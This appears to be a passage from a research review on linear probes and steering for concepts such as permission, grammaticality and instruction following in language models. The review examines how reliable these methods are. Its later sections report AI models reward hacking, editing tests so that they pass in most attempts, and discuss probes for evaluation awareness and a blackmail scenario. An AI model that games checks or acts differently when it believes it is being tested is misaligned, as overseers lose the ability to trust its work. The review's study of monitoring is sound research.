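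Shi reports no word-based baseline for the verdict direction, which matters more for permission. The probe for that direction was perfect on the benchmark's test questions, while Qwen's own answers agreed with the labels only 61% of the time. Qwen may represent the right verdict but fail to give it, as in the studies of games where models didn't act on information that a probe could read. Or the probe may be relying on some other feature of the questions that predicts the label.

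Shi then steered Qwen by adding a vector at layer 10, about 14% as long as a typical hidden state, and measured the log-odds of answering "acceptable" or "yes" instead of "unacceptable" or "no". For acts judged by a rule, adding the style direction raised the log-odds by 2.0 when the act was acceptable and by 2.9 when it was unacceptable. At a lower strength, the style direction changed answers more than twice as much as random vectors did.

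Adding the verdict direction raised the outcome by 1.1 for acceptable acts judged by a rule but lowered it by 0.4 for acceptable acts judged by their consequences. If the direction carried the model's verdict, it should have pushed both towards "acceptable". Removing the two directions had almost no selective effect on the answers, and Shi doesn't claim that the model needs them.

The paper's steering figures also conflict. For acceptable acts judged by a rule, the change is +2.0 in one table and −1.1 in another, with the same steering direction, layer and strength. This makes it hard to rely on the sign of the effect.

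A smaller test used ten scenarios in which following a rule and weighing the consequences lead to opposite answers. In one, a doctor has a single dose of a drug and must choose between a 70-year-old who was first on the waiting list and a child with decades to live. Steering along the style direction corrected three of the ten answers to the rule-based questions and changed none of the answers to the other ten. Shi takes this as evidence that steering doesn't push answers towards "acceptable" in general. But with only ten questions of each kind, the three may have been questions on which the model was nearly undecided. Shi tested no base models, so the study doesn't show whether tuning created either direction.

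### Pushing a verdict across the line

Liga and Yu (2025), in *Which Neurons Nudge Normative Stance?*, tried to shift the moral verdicts of Llama 3 8B Instruct by changing its activations. They used 284 pairs of prompts such as "Lying to save lives is morally" and "Lying to save face is morally". For each pair, they subtracted one prompt's last-token activations from the other's at ten MLP layers, then added a small multiple of the difference while the model read the first prompt.

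At the best steering strength, 57 of the 284 pairs (20.1%) counted as successes, meaning that they shifted by more than 0.078 logits in the expected direction. On neutral prompts about subjects like the weather, 95% of shifts were below this threshold. This is low, since a shift of 0.078 would move a model from 50% to about 52% in favour of "permissible". The model already leaned towards permissive answers on 253 of the pairs, and steering raised this to 278.

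Changing only five neurons in each of two late layers worked on every pair, and reversing the change reversed the effect. But this test used half the threshold, and the researchers first tried each neuron to see which way to push it, so a success rate near 100% is less surprising. They also chose the best strength for the change using the same pairs they report results on. The study shows that small changes near the output can shift a verdict, but it doesn't identify a direction for permissibility, because each pair supplied its own vector.

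### One direction for every kind of permission?

The later study by Liga and colleagues does test whether one direction works across different norms. Besides moral pairs, it includes pairs about prudence, etiquette, aesthetics and evidence. One pair contrasts inspecting the tent before a camping trip with forgetting it. Five annotators who didn't know the intended categories confirmed which standard each pair involves. The researchers averaged the difference between the better and worse versions of the non-moral pairs, then added the average to the hidden state three quarters of the way through the model. This made moral verdicts more favourable in all 14 models, base and tuned.

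It also made judgments more favourable when they weren't about anyone's conduct, such as judgments about a harvest after good or bad weather. The direction therefore seems to represent something like "good" or "bad" in general, and can't be specific to what is permitted.

The models distinguish between the standards in other ways. When asked what a phrase is "a matter of", each model chose the same standard as the annotators for 81% to 92% of the prompts. In most of the eight models tested, removing the direction for moral words weakened moral verdicts by 2% to 11% and affected other verdicts less. Moral verdicts appear to depend mostly on the shared direction, with a small contribution that is specifically moral.

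None of these pairs involves the rules of a game, and no published study appears to test one direction on both moral verdicts and the legality of moves. A shared representation of permission is therefore a conjecture. Testing it would require examples in which being allowed and being good come apart:

| | Allowed | Not allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, good for White | a legal move that wins a queen | an illegal move that would win a queen |
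| Chess, bad for White | a legal move that loses a queen | an illegal move that would lose a queen |
| Everyday life, good for Ana | taking her own umbrella in the rain | taking a stranger's umbrella in the rain |
| Everyday life, bad for Ana | taking her own broken umbrella | taking a stranger's broken umbrella |

A direction for "good" would separate the rows within each domain, and a direction for "allowed" would separate the columns. If a probe trained on the columns of the chess examples also separated the columns of the umbrella examples, that would be the first real evidence for a shared representation. Steering along the same direction should then change the model's judgments about the umbrella and about which chess moves are legal.

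There is reason to expect that a representation of legal game moves would not extend to moral permissibility. OthelloGPT's many small detectors for patterns of discs, for example, would be no use for judging theft. But language models, unlike OthelloGPT, have read many sentences that use "allowed" and "can't" for both games and conduct, so they have had the opportunity to learn a more general representation.

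## Forbidden or merely unlikely: evidence from grammar and event plausibility

Records of chess games contain almost no illegal moves, so a model trained on them learns to give such moves little probability. When it reads an illegal move, its hidden state may reflect only that the move was unexpected. A legality probe could then score well by detecting unexpected moves, even if the model represented nothing about the rules. Being allowed and being likely are probably the hardest to separate of the five properties of an action that such a probe can confuse, because a model learns about both from the same records.

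The same problem comes up in language. A sentence can be ungrammatical or just unusual, and an event can be impossible or just improbable. Several recent studies test whether models represent these differences, and their methods could also be used on games.

### Matching actions on probability

The usual measure of surprise is surprisal:

surprisal = −log p(action, given the text before it)

With natural logarithms, an action with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a surprisal of 6.9. To separate legality from surprise, researchers can compare legal and illegal actions that have the same surprisal. Take the chess opening 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5 d6 4. d4, with Black to move:

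- Moving the king to e7 is legal, but it's such a poor move that it rarely appears in game records.
- Taking the pawn on d4 with the knight looks like an ordinary capture, but it's illegal, because only that knight stands between White's bishop and Black's king.

Suppose the model gives a legal move and an illegal move in the same position a probability of 1 in 1,000 each. A probe that detects only surprise can't tell them apart. Across several hundred such pairs from different positions, a classifier that gets only the surprisal should have an AUROC of 0.5 if the matching worked. If the legality probe does better, the hidden states contain information about legality beyond the move's overall probability.

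A stricter version trains the probe on unlikely legal moves and likely illegal ones, then tests it on ordinary examples. A probe that relied on probability would learn to classify likely moves as illegal, so its AUROC should fall below 0.5.

Illegal moves to which a model assigns high probability are hard to interpret, though. If a strong model gives an illegal move a probability of 30%, it has probably represented the position incorrectly, and a probe that labels the move "legal" may correctly reflect that mistake. Pairing an unlikely legal move with an unlikely illegal one avoids this problem. Chess has many such pairs because most legal moves are bad. OthelloGPT provides few, because it is trained to predict legal moves and gives almost no probability to anything else.

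Emami and colleagues came close to running this test in Blocksworld, where their probes worked even on models that gave nearly every action a negligible probability. But they didn't match individual actions by probability, and two negligible probabilities can still differ greatly, such as 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 billion.

### Improbable and impossible events

In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied sentences about four kinds of event. Chilling a drink with ice is probable, chilling it with snow is improbable, and chilling it with fire is impossible. Chilling it with yesterday is inconceivable, because the sentence makes no sense in any possible world.

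The main set of sentences comes from *Shades of Zero* (2025), which found that people readily distinguish impossible events from inconceivable ones, even though they rate the likelihood of both as near zero. People must therefore be using something other than likelihood. The four kinds of sentence are about equally frequent in ordinary text, so a model can't sort them by frequency alone.

For each pair of categories, Lepori and colleagues took closely matched sentences and averaged the differences between their hidden states at the final full stop. They classified a new pair of sentences by checking which one's hidden state lay further along the resulting vector. They then tested the vectors on three other datasets, some with other kinds of violation. For example, the impossible events used to build the vectors break physical laws, while one of the new datasets includes somebody being born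 with two wings.

The 11 models came from the GPT-2, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families. Their names are those of base models, so the findings may not apply to instruction-tuned ones. In models with at least two billion weights, the vectors separated every pair of categories at least as well as sentence probability did, and sometimes much better. Brown University's press release *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026) reports roughly 85% accuracy even for the most similar categories, such as improbable and impossible, where guessing would give 50%.

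Probability can be a badly misleading guide to whether an event is possible. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, compared sentences in which a car gets a parking ticket from "the explorer" or from "the brake". An explorer could conceivably write a parking ticket and a brake couldn't, but "brake" has more to do with cars. On pairs like this, all the base models tested gave the possible sentence the higher probability no more often than chance, and many did so less often. In a family of models with 14 million to 12 billion weights, accuracy didn't rise above chance at any size.

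Lepori and colleagues' vectors reliably separated the sentences in the same kind of pair. This is stronger evidence than a matched comparison would be, because choosing by probability would give the wrong answer here. The vectors also distinguished "The teacher bought the laptop" from "The laptop bought the teacher", which a classifier that only counts words can't do.

The distinctions emerge in the same order as models get larger, from early layers to late ones, and over the course of training (which the researchers checked in one seven-billion-parameter OLMo model). Inconceivable events separate from the rest first, then probable events from impossible ones, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. That last distinction is the closest to "forbidden or merely unlikely". If legality behaves similarly, a small model could distinguish illegal moves from ordinary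 ones but not yet from rare legal ones.

The vectors also partly predict where people disagree. The researchers used each scenario's position along three of the vectors to predict how many people would call it possible, and did the same with sentence probability. These are some of their examples from Gemma 2 9B:

| "Someone is about to..." | People who call it possible | Predicted from vectors | Predicted from probability |
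|---|---|---|---|
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |

The paper presents these as illustrations, but the vectors also predicted people's answers better than probability did across three datasets.

It's less clear what the vector between improbable and impossible represents. A sentence's position along it correlates with how likely people think the event is, how easily they can picture it, and whether the sentence makes sense and is grammatical. So the vector may partly represent whether anything at all is wrong with the sentence.

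Some preliminary evidence suggests that the vectors can affect a model's output. When steered towards "impossible", Gemma 2 2B completed "Someone fed the child with a" with phrases such as "new song" and "video game". Across 30 such openings, steering towards "improbable", "impossible" and "inconceivable" produced increasingly surprising text. But the only comparison was with unsteered text, and a random vector of the same length might also make the text more surprising simply by disrupting the model.

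### Ungrammatical and unlikely sentences

"The key to the cabinets are on the table" is ungrammatical, but it's a common kind of mistake. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with a correct sentence that people are much less likely to write, a long one about a key too rusty to fit its keyhole. Grammar therefore provides cases where an ungrammatical sentence is more likely than a correct one.

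Wang and colleagues took 50,000 sentences from books and newspapers and damaged a copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They trained a linear probe to distinguish the originals from the damaged copies, then tested it on three sets of examples that linguists use to study grammar. In six base models with between one and nine billion weights, the probe predicted grammaticality better than the sentence's length-adjusted probability did. On pairs of grammatical sentences that differ only in plausibility, the probe did worse than probability. A probe that only estimated probability should not show this reversal.

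The probe's scores also correlated only weakly to moderately with sentence probability, with coefficients from 0.09 to 0.47. Without further training, the English probe worked to some extent in other languages. For Gemma 2 9B, its AUROC was 0.83 in Swedish and 0.67 in Chinese, compared with 0.66 and 0.58 for sentence probability.

The same study also makes the rival explanation hard to dismiss. A linear regression on the hidden states explained 51% to 73% of the variation in sentence probability, so a grammar probe could be using that information. Adding sentence probability as an extra input didn't consistently improve the probe's performance, so either probability adds nothing useful about grammar or the probe was already using it.

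Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, addressed this with a version of the stricter test. They also used a difference between averages as their direction, in 25 pretrained models with 14 million to 14 billion weights. In one condition, they computed the direction from grammatical sentences in the least probable fifth and ungrammatical sentences in the most probable fifth, then tested it on ordinary sentences from a different dataset. Accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points in any model, whereas a probe that relied on sentence probability should have failed badly.

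Li and Kim's probes also transfer between grammatical phenomena, such as from subject–verb agreement to the rules for words like "ever" and "any". They fitted a probe on each of 40 datasets and tested it on all of them. They counted a test as a success if accuracy was significantly higher than with shuffled labels and the gap was at least five points. When they left out tests within the same phenomenon, the success rate at the end of the sentence fell by only 2.2 points on average. This suggests a fairly general signal for ungrammaticality rather than one detector per rule. Evidence of this kind is missing for Blocksworld.

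However, the signal is often weak. On English sentences, successful probes in five of the strongest models averaged 66.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes fitted on grammar also separated sentences by properties such as plausibility in 11% of tests, compared with 56% for grammar. But removing the direction shared with those properties barely affected the grammar results.

Neither study completely rules out surprise as the explanation, because both measured the probability of whole sentences. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" can be fairly probable overall even if "are" was much less likely than "is". A probe that detects one unexpected word could therefore pass Li and Kim's test. They found that the signal appears at the word that makes the sentence ungrammatical and not before it, which is consistent with detecting either ungrammaticality or surprise. In a chess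 experiment, the move corresponds to that word, so matching moves on their own probability would be a stricter control.

### Looking for dedicated violation features

Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, got a mostly negative result. They used sparse autoencoders to look for features that are more active on ungrammatical sentences than on grammatical versions that differ in one word. They then switched off the best candidates at one layer and measured how the sentences' log probabilities changed, compared with switching off the same number of random features. A true violation detector had to meet three criteria:

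- Effect on violations: without the features, ungrammatical sentences become more probable.
- Stability: grammatical sentences keep about the same probability.
- Preferential effect: the features affect ungrammatical sentences more than grammatical ones.

The table shows how many of the 13 grammatical phenomena met each criterion in at least one layer, counting only results that passed the paper's statistical tests.

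| | GPT-2 | Gemma 3 270M | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3.5 2B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on violations | 9 | 13 | 13 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| Stability | 6 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Preferential effect | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| All three in one layer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hardy and Padó don't specify whether the Gemma and Qwen models are base or instruction-tuned. They conclude that the features often carry information about a sentence's general fluency. This partly supports the rival explanation, since a feature for surprise would also affect grammatical sentences.

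The criteria are strict enough to exclude effects that appear fairly selective. In GPT-2, switching off the features for agreement between determiners and nouns ("these cats", not "these cat") raised the log probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.185 on average and that of grammatical ones by only 0.046. This result failed two of the criteria. It failed on stability because 0.046, though within the allowed 0.05, was significantly different from the effect of random features (0.018).

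It failed the third criterion because the paper's formula requires ungrammatical sentences to be more probable than grammatical ones when the features are turned off. Grammatical sentences still had an average lead of 0.52, compared with 0.65 when random features were turned off. A feature that contributes only part of the penalty for a violation would usually fail in the same way.

The methods also differ in what they can detect. A linear probe can combine small clues from thousands of hidden-state values, while Hardy and Padó needed a handful of features whose removal has a clean effect. Wang and colleagues found that probes did reasonably well even when limited to a small random selection of these values, which suggests that the information is widely spread. Hardy and Padó suspect that it may be distributed over several layers, or that their autoencoders or feature selection missed it.

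Another problem is that Hardy and Padó's experiment judges the features by their effect on probability. If a model represents grammaticality separately from probability, as the probing studies suggest, removing that representation may hardly change the probabilities, and the experiment would miss it. The two results are compatible if models represent violations in a form that a probe can read but that has little effect on a sentence's probability. So far, little evidence supports the stronger claim that violations have dedicated features that lower a sentence's probability.

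### From grammar to prohibition

These studies make it more plausible that a legality probe could detect something other than how unlikely an action is, because models trained only to predict text seem to represent some violations separately from the overall probability of a sentence. Grammatical rules most closely resemble the constitutive rules of games like chess, where an illegal move is impossible within the game, much as an ungrammatical string isn't an English sentence.

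But almost everything a model reads during training follows the rules of English, so it has billions of examples to learn them from. When a prompt states a rule such as "corners are off limits", the model has only that one sentence to go on. The two studies that probed for grammaticality also deliberately excluded instruction-tuned and chat models, so they don't show how a model represents a rule it has just been told to follow.

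Prohibition differs from both impossibility and bad grammar. Driving at 80 in a 70 zone is possible and common, and a sentence describing it is grammatical. A vector for impossible events should therefore group it with possible events, while a vector for forbidden actions should group it with other forbidden actions. Everyday prohibitions like this are useful for experiments because many of the actions they forbid are likely, unlike illegal chess moves.

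Matching on probability can also remove too much in an instruction-tuned model. If the model gives an action a low probability because it represents the action as forbidden, the low probability results from the representation the probe is meant to find. Matching would then exclude the clearest cases and make the probe look worse than it is.

One way around this is to change the probability without changing the rule. A prompt could state the speed limit, describe a driver who is late for work on an empty road, and ask either what she may do or what she will probably do. Speeding should be a likely answer to the second question but not to the first, though it's illegal in both. A probe for permission should give speeding about the same score under both questions, and a different score if the prompt raises the speed limit to 90.

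## Whether a probe survives a new prompt, rule or model

A probe could pass the speed-limit test and still fail if the prompt said "maximum speed" instead of "speed limit", if the rule were about parking, or if the experimenters switched to another model. Researchers call success after any of these changes robustness or generalisation, but each supports a different claim.

| What changes | What researchers reuse | What success would show about permission |
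|---|---|---|
| The wording of the prompt | The same probe | The probe doesn't depend on particular phrases |
| The rules or the game | The same probe | The model represents different prohibitions in a similar way |
| The model | Only the method, with a newly trained probe | Something that predicts permission is readable in both models |
| The model | The direction itself, converted for the new model | Both models represent the probed property in corresponding ways |

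Only a test on new rules directly addresses whether a model has a general representation of permission. A probe that detects a stern tone rather than permission could still work after many rewordings of the prompt, and a similar probe would probably work in any model that has read a lot of English. In two partial tests on new rules, board edits carried over between Othello variants, and a probe for following norms carried over between true and false norms.

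The studies in this section probe for related properties, such as whether a model is being tested or is about to cheat. They show how far a direction can shift when conditions change. This matters for legality probes because researchers build them the same way.

### Rewording the prompt

A probe that is nearly perfect on one set of questions can fail when similar questions are reworded. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), a direction for honesty had an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on questions like those used to build it, but only 0.52 to 0.59 on reworded questions. Replacing individual words lowered the AUROC about as much as translating the questions into another language and back. Replacing words is the lighter change, which suggests that rewording was not the only cause of the drop. The reworded questions were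 also held out from training, which may explain part of it.

A probe that works with one prompt wording may fail with another, even if a new probe fitted to the second wording would work. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) looked for a representation of causal direction (which of two things causes the other) in Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, using five prompt templates, one of them in Chinese. Probes fitted separately to each template were right at least 95% of the time, but no single probe direction worked across all five. This would be a serious limitation for a company that wanted to monitor access requests, because it couldn't train a probe for every phrase an employee might use.

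However, some effects of a prompt are fairly stable across wordings, at least in Llama 3 8B Instruct and for one kind of question. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) measured how the model's hidden states change when a prompt asks about a different attribute of the same text. A transformation fitted to a reworded prompt predicted the hidden states under the original prompt about as well as one fitted to the original, except in the earliest layers.

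### Thirty-six ways to announce a test

The most thorough study of wording concerns evaluation awareness, or whether a model represents that somebody is testing it. Researchers usually look for a direction that represents this by subtracting the average hidden state for prompts that describe ordinary use from the average for prompts that announce a test. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six descriptions of a test and six of ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs. The task in each prompt stayed the same, so only the description could change the direction. The study covers ten small instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and SmolLM families.

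Directions built from the same pair of descriptions but different tasks were practically identical, with an average cosine of 0.9995. For directions built from different pairs, the cosine was 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. They were far more similar than random directions would be, but too different to treat as the same direction. About 27% of the variance in the directions was common to all pairs, and nearly all the rest was specific to individual descriptions.

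Noël then scored each direction on 400 other prompts labelled as tests or ordinary use. The score is the largest distance between the AUROC and 0.5 at any layer, so a score of 0.17 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.67 (or 0.33, with the direction reversed). The table shows the scores for the four Qwen 2.5 models. In every row, a test is described as an oversight trial monitored by humans, and only the description of ordinary use changes.

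| Description of ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a live task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model serving an application | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Larger models appear more aware of being tested in the first row but less aware in the last. Across the 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 negative. The results of two earlier studies conflicted on this trend, but both fall within the range that a single method can produce with different descriptions.

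Four models are very few for a correlation, but the trends aren't just noise from the choice of test prompts. When Noël split the 400 prompts in half and calculated each trend on both halves, the two sets of slopes correlated at 0.78. In two other model families, Qwen3 and OLMo 2, the sign of the trend also varied with the descriptions.

Many of these descriptions differ in more than wording. Working as an agent is a different situation from chatting privately, and being monitored is different from taking a benchmark test, so even a model that represented all these situations accurately would give different directions. The study therefore shows that a single pair of descriptions is a poor way to define a broad concept, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of paraphrasing a sentence. Legality probes have the same problem, since "not allowed" can mean "not on the list of readers", "against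 the rules of chess" or "illegal under the traffic code".

A classifier that only counted words could also separate the prompts used for scoring, with an AUROC of 0.993, largely because the test prompts were multiple-choice questions and the others were real user requests. To test how well a meaningless direction would score, Noël built directions from prompts whose labels had been randomly swapped. On one earlier study's data, these directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores.

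### How many wordings are enough

More test prompts can't fix this. Noël calculates the reliability of a comparison between models as:

reliability = M / (M + F/k + I/n + R/(kn))

The variance has four sources: real differences between models, descriptions that favour some models over others, test prompts that do the same, and a remainder. In the main experiment, the variance from descriptions was 13 times as large as the variance from test prompts. With one pair of descriptions and one set of prompts, reliability was 0.018, where 1 would be perfect and 0.80 is a common target. Unlimited test prompts would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited descriptions would raise it to 0.54.

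The often-quoted recommendation of about nine pairs assumes that models differ as much as published scores imply. The differences measured in Qwen 2.5 were smaller, and no number of pairs would reach the target there without more test prompts. The OLMo 2 models needed ten pairs. These estimates are rough because each is based on only four models, but one pair is clearly too few. Noël also recommends reporting each pair's score instead of an average, along with the score of a meaningless direction.

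Papers often leave out details such as which layers count towards the maximum or how the experimenters handled blank tokens. Across 12 ways of filling in these details, the choice accounted for 27.5% of the variance in scores, more than any other single source.

For legality, the equivalent would be to combine several phrasings of permission ("may", "is authorised to", "has access") with several phrasings of prohibition ("must not", "is off limits to", "isn't on the list"). With only one such pair, a higher AUROC in a larger model wouldn't show that the larger model represents permission better.

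### New tasks and new kinds of instruction

A probe is less likely to survive a change of rule than a change in the rule's wording. Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, using simple instructions that a program can check. They paired the same 100 writing tasks with five types of instruction, such as including certain words, avoiding certain words or ending with a set phrase. They then used a linear probe to predict, from the last token of the prompt, whether the model's answer would follow the instruction.

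| AUROC before the answer begins | New tasks, familiar types of instruction | New type of instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Phi-3 mini | 0.88 | 0.55 |

The probe did fairly well on new tasks but was close to guessing on a type of instruction missing from its training data. When Heo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 23 types of instruction in eight categories, each model's average was still between 0.41 and 0.57. Results for single categories ranged from 0.10 to 0.95, but the most extreme ones came from categories where a model nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed, so there were few examples of the rarer outcome.

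Even the probe's success on new tasks may be less impressive than it seems, because some types of instruction are much harder than others. Llama 2 7B included required words 79% of the time but avoided forbidden words only 19% of the time. Based on the success rates in the paper, a classifier that used only the type of instruction to predict success would have an AUROC of about 0.81 for Llama 2 7B, slightly above the probe's 0.77. It would match or beat the probe in the other three models, with AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.91. These comparisons assume that one probe covered all five types, as the paper's description suggests.

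If so, the probe may have learned only which type of instruction the prompt contains, which would explain why it works on new tasks but fails on new types of instruction. To show that it learned more than this, the probe would have to beat a control that shuffles the labels within each type, as with game moves that are legal in most positions.

Steering experiments give some support for the direction. Adding the direction to the hidden state raised the share of followed instructions by 2 to 6 percentage points, while adding random vectors lowered it. However, Heo and colleagues measured this gain on the same data they used to build the direction. They also found that rephrasing a prompt moved the hidden state along the direction more than simplifying the instruction or choosing a more familiar task did. They tested this on only 20 prompts about forbidden words, in the two Llama models, but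 the result is consistent with the pattern of probes depending on wording.

### One check or many

In *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026) asked whether models have a general representation of satisfying a constraint. They used three instruction-tuned models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 0.5B) and nine tasks, ranging from writing a sentence with exactly four words to writing a positive review. Each example paired a request with a text that either satisfied it or didn't.

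Rocchetti and Ferrara's design is closer to a test of legality than that of Heo and colleagues, who predicted whether the model would comply. Rocchetti and Ferrara tested whether the hidden states reflect that a text complies, and took most of their texts from other models and existing collections. A Blocksworld probe similarly classifies actions that the experimenters added to a plan.

A general probe trained on all nine tasks did somewhat worse than separate probes for each task. Averaged over layers, positions and types of probe, its accuracy was 72% in Llama, 68% in Gemma and 63% in Qwen, compared with averages of 76%, 75% and 71% for the separate probes. This gap doesn't show whether the tasks share a signal, because a general probe can reach a decent score by adding up nine unrelated signals, just as a legality probe could add up many small detectors in OthelloGPT.

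Applying the probe for one task to another is a better test, but it worked only for some pairs. In Llama, for example, the probe for staying on topic was right 78% to 87% of the time on the sentiment and word-avoidance tasks. Removing the information the general probe used hardly affected most of the separate probes, which also suggests that they don't depend on a common signal.

Two of the tasks have opposite rules. The sentence "I live in a tiny house" satisfies a request to use the word "house" and violates a request to avoid it. When Rocchetti and Ferrara grouped the tasks by the similarity of their representations, these two fell into the same group in Gemma but into different groups in Llama and Qwen. If each model represented following the rule the same way in both tasks, the two should have been in the same group in all three models.

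The paper's probes were at chance before the answer began and 85% to 95% accurate once it was under way. This doesn't show, as the paper also claims, that models monitor constraints while writing rather than planning in advance. The answers already existed, often from another model, so the hidden states before an answer couldn't reflect which one would follow. Heo and colleagues could predict compliance before the answer, but this doesn't contradict the paper's result because in their experiment the model wrote the answer itself.

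Together, the two studies are evidence against a single signal for following instructions that linear probes can easily find, although probes trained on more varied instructions might find a direction that these experiments missed. Given these results, it is unsafe to assume that a probe trained on chess moves will work on file permissions.

### The situation and the coming action

A probe can also fail by detecting the circumstances of an action instead of the action itself. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi tested whether hidden states can reveal a harmful action before the model takes it. They ran a different experiment on each of three instruction-tuned models.

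The first study used a direction that separated a fine-tuned version of Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B from the original with an AUROC of 1.000. The researchers then used this direction as an alarm, with a threshold for what counts as dangerous. The alarm never went off, either in 143 contexts recorded just before the model's turn or in 342 cases where the researchers had started an unsafe answer and the model continued it.

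So the direction could separate two models perfectly and still be useless for predicting what either would do. Fine-tuning can change hidden states in many ways, and any of these changes would separate the two versions. The alarm never went off, so anyone relying on it would have missed every dangerous case. The direction may still have contained some information, since dangerous cases might have scored slightly higher than harmless ones while staying below the threshold.

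In the second experiment, on Llama 3.1 8B, probes read the hidden state at the end of an unsafe opening that the experimenters had written for the model. The probes identified the subject of the prompt with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for predicting what the model would do next reached an AUROC of 0.801, but its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points better than always predicting the more common outcome. When Fomin and colleagues trained a probe on one subject and tested it on another, it gave no improvement in five of six combinations.

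A probe meant to detect a behaviour can easily detect the subject instead if the model behaves badly more often with some subjects than others. Suppose the model continues 80% of unsafe answers about hacking but only 20% of those about medicine. A probe that recognises hacking will then predict the behaviour quite well across both subjects, but not when tested only on hacking. This is the same shortcut as recognising the type of instruction in the study by Heo and colleagues.

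The third experiment used emotion directions in Gemma 3 27B, in a scenario where the model could use blackmail. Two prompts with the same beginning had indistinguishable hidden states until the first word that differed, necessarily so because the model can't use later text. Steering with the emotion directions looked less specific once the researchers compared it with steering towards unrelated subjects such as cats and the weather.

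Permission is separate from both the situation and what the model does next. If an intern and a payroll clerk ask for the same file, a permission probe should score the two requests differently, and its score for the intern's request shouldn't depend on whether the model refuses. The Othello and Blocksworld experiments tested legal and illegal actions in the same state, which rules out a probe that responds only to the situation.

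### Carrying a direction into another model

Researchers can repeat the experiment by training a new probe on a second model. A similar score makes the result less likely to be an accident of one model. But both probes can rely on the same shortcut in the data, such as "must not" appearing in every forbidden example.

A direction can't simply be copied, because each model has its own coordinates and often a different number of them. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, converted directions between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, all trained to follow instructions. They gave the models the same neutral sentences and fitted a matrix T and an offset c that predict the hidden states of model A from those of model B:

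h_A ≈ T h_B + c

Substituting this into the score of a probe w from model A gives:

w·h_A ≈ w·(T h_B + c) = (Tᵀw)·h_B + w·c

The converted probe for model B is therefore Tᵀw, and the last term only shifts the threshold. A steering vector is a change in A's hidden state, so converting it for B requires a matrix fitted in the opposite direction, from A to B.

Converted probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept 81% to 91% of the advantage over guessing that B's own probes had, even though the matrices were fitted without any labels for truth or sentiment. For example, if B's own probe had an AUROC of 0.90, a converted probe that kept 85% of the advantage would reach 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.40 = 0.84. Steering vectors lost more of their effect than probes did in 11 of 12 comparisons, but only three of the comparisons were clear-cut by the criteria the researchers had set in advance.

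Within each model, too, the direction that worked best as a probe was almost never the best for steering. The best probe avoids directions along which examples of the same class vary a lot, while steering worked better close to the difference between the two classes' averages. If steering along a legality probe's direction has no effect, researchers should also try the difference between the averages before concluding that the model doesn't use the information.

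*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) had already moved directions between two sizes of Gemma 2. Its steering vectors changed the language in which both models answered. That makes the method more credible, but language, truth and sentiment are broad properties of a text. These results don't show whether the method works for permission, which depends on an action and a rule together.

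A perfect conversion would show that the two models represent some property in corresponding ways, but not that the property is permission. The matrix carries over whatever the probe responds to, even if that is the word "finance" or a stern tone. Conversion is therefore most useful once researchers have established in one model what the probe detects.

### Shortcuts that resemble illegal moves

The best evidence that a direction for misconduct can carry over to new tasks comes from reward hacking, where a model gets the reward for a task without doing it as intended. For example, a model asked to repair a program might edit the tests so that they pass. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that the open models Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max did this kind of thing in 50% to 96% of their attempts at three sets of agentic tasks.

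Goodfire found a direction by subtracting average hidden states on simple, artificial code examples. The company says that probes for this signal work well beyond their training data, and that they detect hacking that another model misses when it reads the hacking model's written reasoning. Going from such simple examples to long tasks with tools is a large step. But accuracy is a poor measure where 96% of attempts involve hacking, because a monitor that flags every attempt would be right 96% of the time. The rate of false alarms on honest attempts is a much better test.

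To see what the direction represents, the company looked for internet texts that activate it strongly. One was about computers built to do well in speed tests rather than in ordinary use, and another was about a program that hid information in an image to cheat at its task. These examples suggest that the direction represents a concept broader than any particular coding trick. They also suggest that it activates when a model reads about cheating, so a probe might react when a model considers a shortcut and decides against it.

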